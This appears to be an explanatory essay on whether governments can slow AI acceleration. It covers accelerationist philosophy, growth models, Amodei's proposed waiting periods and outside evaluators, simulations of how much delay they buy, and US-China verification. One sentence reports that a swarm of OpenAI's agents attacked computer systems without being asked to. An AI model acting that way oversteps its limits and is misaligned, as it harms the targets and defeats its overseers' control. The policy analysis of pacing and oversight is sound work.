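Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR's researchers had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other AI developers move faster.

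## Can societies steer the acceleration?

Governments could probably slow AI research, but the most detailed proposals of late 2026 would delay it by only months. Some writers think even that much delay is impossible, because competition moves faster than any institution can react. Others think slowing down would be a mistake.

### Nick Land's runaway process

The British philosopher Nick Land is the best-known defender of the view that nobody can steer the acceleration. He is the key figure in accelerationism, a term the critic Benjamin Noys coined. According to e-flux's *Escape Velocities*, Noys applied it to several French thinkers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who suggested pushing the market process further instead of withdrawing from it.

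Land describes trade and industry as a positive feedback loop, in which profits pay for machines that bring in more profit. A regulator, like a thermostat, instead corrects any drift from a set point. In his account, the loop outruns every such correction, and people are temporary hosts of the process who do not control it. In *Teleoplexy* (2014) he wrote that "acceleration is techonomic time". *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* explains the phrase by comparing capitalism to a game in which each move also changes the rules, which would make a regulation another move in the game.

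The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The loop between capital and technology runs away unless something restrains it.
2. Competition is so strong that no company or country can afford to restrain it.
3. Acceleration leaves less time for each decision, and institutions cannot decide any faster.

The premise about runaway growth is mistaken because positive feedback does not always make growth accelerate. If the feedback exponent is 1 or less, the growth rate never rises. American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate of about 2% a year for over a century. The older feedback loop between population and technology did accelerate growth, but it ended without anyone regulating it. Philosophical argument cannot settle whether AI raises the exponent above 1, because that depends on the returns to research.

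*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, partly supports the premise about competition. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But while a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, it doesn't lose ground by obeying a rule that binds them too.

States and scientists have sometimes restricted new technologies. In 1974, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments, then resumed them under safety guidelines about two years later. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, but rising costs contributed as much as caution, and France and China kept building. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Restraint has therefore worked best where outsiders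 could see who was complying. AI is easier to monitor than biology because it depends on a few chip suppliers and very large data centres, but the reward for cheating could be much larger.

Land himself once gave politics more credit. In an early book that roselyddon quotes in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, he wrote that political intervention had always restrained competition. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an academic critique, argues that Land follows real tendencies of capitalism but contradicts himself when he claims that capital is breaking free of people.

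Land's remaining premise, about time, doesn't depend on his philosophy. He observes that people assume the time available for deliberation is fixed, when it can change and may be shrinking.

### Redirect it, welcome it or defend against it

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to keep the acceleration but change who directs it. In their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), they argued that capitalism holds technology back by steering it towards trivial products and short-term profit. They wanted a left-wing movement to take over capitalism's infrastructure and plan its use. One of their models was Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s that linked state-owned factories to a central control room by telex.

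Land replied that nobody can separate acceleration from capital, but his argument relies on defining capital as whatever can reliably feed acceleration. In the growth models, somebody must reinvest output to sustain the loop, but the equations are the same whoever owns the machines. Ownership greatly affects who gains, since almost all the extra income in the extreme scenario for 2030 goes to the owners of capital. The manifesto's practical weakness is that planned economies have been good at building more of what already exists but worse at inventing, and explosive growth requires both.

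Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, welcomes the acceleration as it is. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues that the growth of intelligence follows from thermodynamics and that people should help it along. The investor Marc Andreessen took a similar position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He borrowed Land's image of a machine made of technology and capital but saw it as a source of abundance, and he argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

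Delaying advanced AI would also delay its benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a four-month delay would result in roughly 2 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about one in 4,000. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether extra time would reduce the risk at all. Some supporters of acceleration think extra time would help even on their own terms. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) adapts a military saying into "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

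Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a middle course in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants societies to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that a computer can prove secure. He calls this d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". This approach makes the world harder to damage without intervening in the AI feedback loop.

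But defence also takes time. AI might help design a better air filter in a day, but fitting it in every school and hospital would take years. Defences of this kind also do little against an AI system that people have already put in charge of something important. Buterin seems to accept that these defences may not be enough. In a 2025 follow-up, he discussed giving international bodies the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

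### Three hundred years in a decade

The faster AI could advance technology as a whole, the less time institutions would have to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that the decade after AI matches the world's human researchers could bring as much progress as more than 300 years at the present pace.

The model is Jones's research equation with a lambda of 0.75 and a beta of 2.4. At present the world's research effort grows by about 4% a year, which in the model raises productivity by 1.25% a year. In the conservative case, research effort grows fivefold a year once AI reaches parity, because better algorithms multiply AI labour by 2.5 a year and additional chips double it. After ten years there is 10 million times as much research effort, and technology is about 50 times as productive.

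The case is conservative in assuming no software intelligence explosion and no growth in the size of training runs. But it assumes that the computing power available to run AI keeps doubling every year for a decade, a thousandfold increase.

The answer depends much more on what research needs besides thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss two alternatives, in which research is slowed by physical work or by experiments that must be done in sequence. The table below shows what these and some other variations would mean over ten years. Its figures come from solving the equation in continuous time, which gives a slightly lower result for the main case than theirs.

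| Assumption | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Research effort keeps growing by 4% a year | 10 |
| Research effort doubles every year | 80 |
| Research effort grows fivefold every year | 280 |
| The same, but laboratories and physical work have a weight of 30% and don't grow | 170 |
| The same, but each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the pace | 70 |
| Unlimited thinking, but physical inputs are hard to replace (sigma of 0.5) and grow by 4% a year | 20 |

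The 70-year case is optimistic because it ignores the fact that new ideas get harder to find. The last row applies the weak-links argument to research itself. If thinking cannot replace experiments, even infinite thinking would only double the pace of research until there are more robots and laboratories too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. AI could also put the equivalent of millions of years of work into planning each scarce experiment. They consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow down. The mathematical results of 2026 support their claim about mathematics, but there is much less evidence about fields that need laboratories. Even 70 years of progress in ten years would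 be seven times the pace today's institutions are used to.

### Why response time matters more than the final level

Suppose AI eventually becomes a thousand times as capable as it is today, which takes about ten doublings. If that takes 30 years, AI's capability doubles about once in the three years it might take to pass a law. If it takes two years, AI reaches the same final level before the law passes.

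Three years is a realistic estimate of how long regulation takes. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. In that much time, METR's time horizon would grow roughly 600-fold at its recent pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". It would be as if technology advanced at its normal speed but people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

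Amodei describes political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI advisers could help officials decide faster, but some delays are written into law. American drug regulators, for example, must announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this rule may have delayed the first Covid vaccine. They therefore recommend starting now on work that cannot be rushed later, such as designing new institutions and removing rules that stop governments from using advanced AI.

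If institutions cannot speed up enough, the alternative is to slow the AI. The proposed measures act on the feedback loop in different ways.

| Measure | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|
| Waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research | Lengthens the generation time |
| Pause | Stops the loop while it lasts |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Slows every step |
| Outside testing, with power to block a model | Keeps an unsafe model out of the loop |
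| Monitoring of research automation | No direct effect, but shows when to use the other measures |

### From a letter to a waiting period

The July 2026 letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the first signatories. These include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the request came from people who set the pace of AI development as well as from junior staff.

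In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thought slowing down would have been pointless in 2023, when researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

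His plan had three parts: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. They matter for the other two parts because without them a company could break a speed limit without anyone outside knowing.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, submit it to outside testing, and admit evaluators. The government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make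 the wait much longer.

Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, and the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed a training run, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had already described how such a law could work. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, which starts the clock. Until the wait ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing, except in an emergency that the auditor recognised. Training could continue in the meantime. A ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing, and better algorithms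 would pile up, ready for a sudden jump.

### How much time would a wait buy?

A waiting period has the same effect as the construction delay in a self-copying industry. Suppose the pace of AI progress depends on the best model that researchers may use, and every improvement has to wait before anyone can use it. The formula for delayed factories, g = c × e^(−g × τ), then applies to AI too, with τ as the length of the wait. It gives these doubling times for AI's ability:

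| No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 375 days | 405 days | 423 days |
| 90 days | 99 days | 125 days | 140 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days | 37 days |

A waiting period hardly affects slow progress but strongly limits fast progress. Amodei aptly likens it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But it is a poor way to postpone explosive growth, because it has little effect until that growth is well under way.

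More detailed simulations give similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the proposal using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because it accumulates over several generations of AI models, but it is still short because researchers keep working with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.

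Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a required 60–90 day wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5–5 months. Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. If it covered only models with "significantly greater" abilities, a company could release a series of small upgrades to its own researchers and never wait. The rule annawang suggests would close this loophole by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait.

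Lifland's result and Gould and Bostock's come from versions of the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But both are far below the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. At Gould and Bostock's ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and probably more, since the ratio falls as the wait gets longer. The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months.

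The training delay would achieve even less. Anthropic put off its next large run by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this slows overall progress by only two or three days, because the company's researchers can still make progress on other work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day wait. He compares AI companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If AI reaches a critical level after six more generations, as he assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. I think his criticism of the wait's length is fair, but it overlooks a practical benefit. A company that has tried a short wait will know what its staff did during it and which exceptions they requested, and a legislature would need that information to mandate a longer wait.

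Testing could add more time than waiting if it gave governments grounds to stop a model altogether. Lifland supports giving governments this authority but expects disputes over when to use it, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature to settle them. He prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, since an inspector can measure computing power without judging whether a model is safe.

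### Who would gain from a speed limit?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei had already acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

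Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks a leading company can do more to raise safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place.

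Some details of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection would usually ask for one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. The waiting period would also be hardest on the company with the best model. Mandatory audits and evaluators are easier to explain as capture, because they would burden a small developer more than Anthropic, but limiting them to the most capable models would remove most of that burden.

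Antitrust law is an obstacle mainly for voluntary agreements. It restricts deals between competitors, and a promise by rival companies to improve their products more slowly could look like a deal to limit competition, even if the purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

A waiting period imposed by Congress would largely avoid this difficulty, because companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with their rivals. The objection applies more to the companies' joint limits in the September plan than to the law Amodei outlined in November. It is also a reason to doubt that companies could act together quickly while Congress debates.

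### Would China wait too?

A national speed limit can erase a country's lead. If the best Chinese models were three months behind the best American ones, the 3.5–5 month delay that Lifland expects from a 60–90 day wait would be enough to close that gap. The gap is hard to measure because companies don't release all their models. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, which would hold them back more as research came to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers.

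Amodei wants to widen the United States' lead over China in other ways. According to Mowshowitz, he backs three bills to restrain China's AI development and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Lifland thinks this underestimates the time needed. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

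The choice between the two depends on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knows. If a few months of extra work would be enough, a lead of a few months provides the time to do it. If the work takes a decade, the waiting period hardly matters unless China has one too. The two governments have made a start. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

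Each side would also have to be able to check that the other was keeping to any agreement. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or using a new model to design the next one, because the building looks the same from outside. To enforce a waiting period, each country would probably have to let evaluators whom the other trusted work inside its leading companies.
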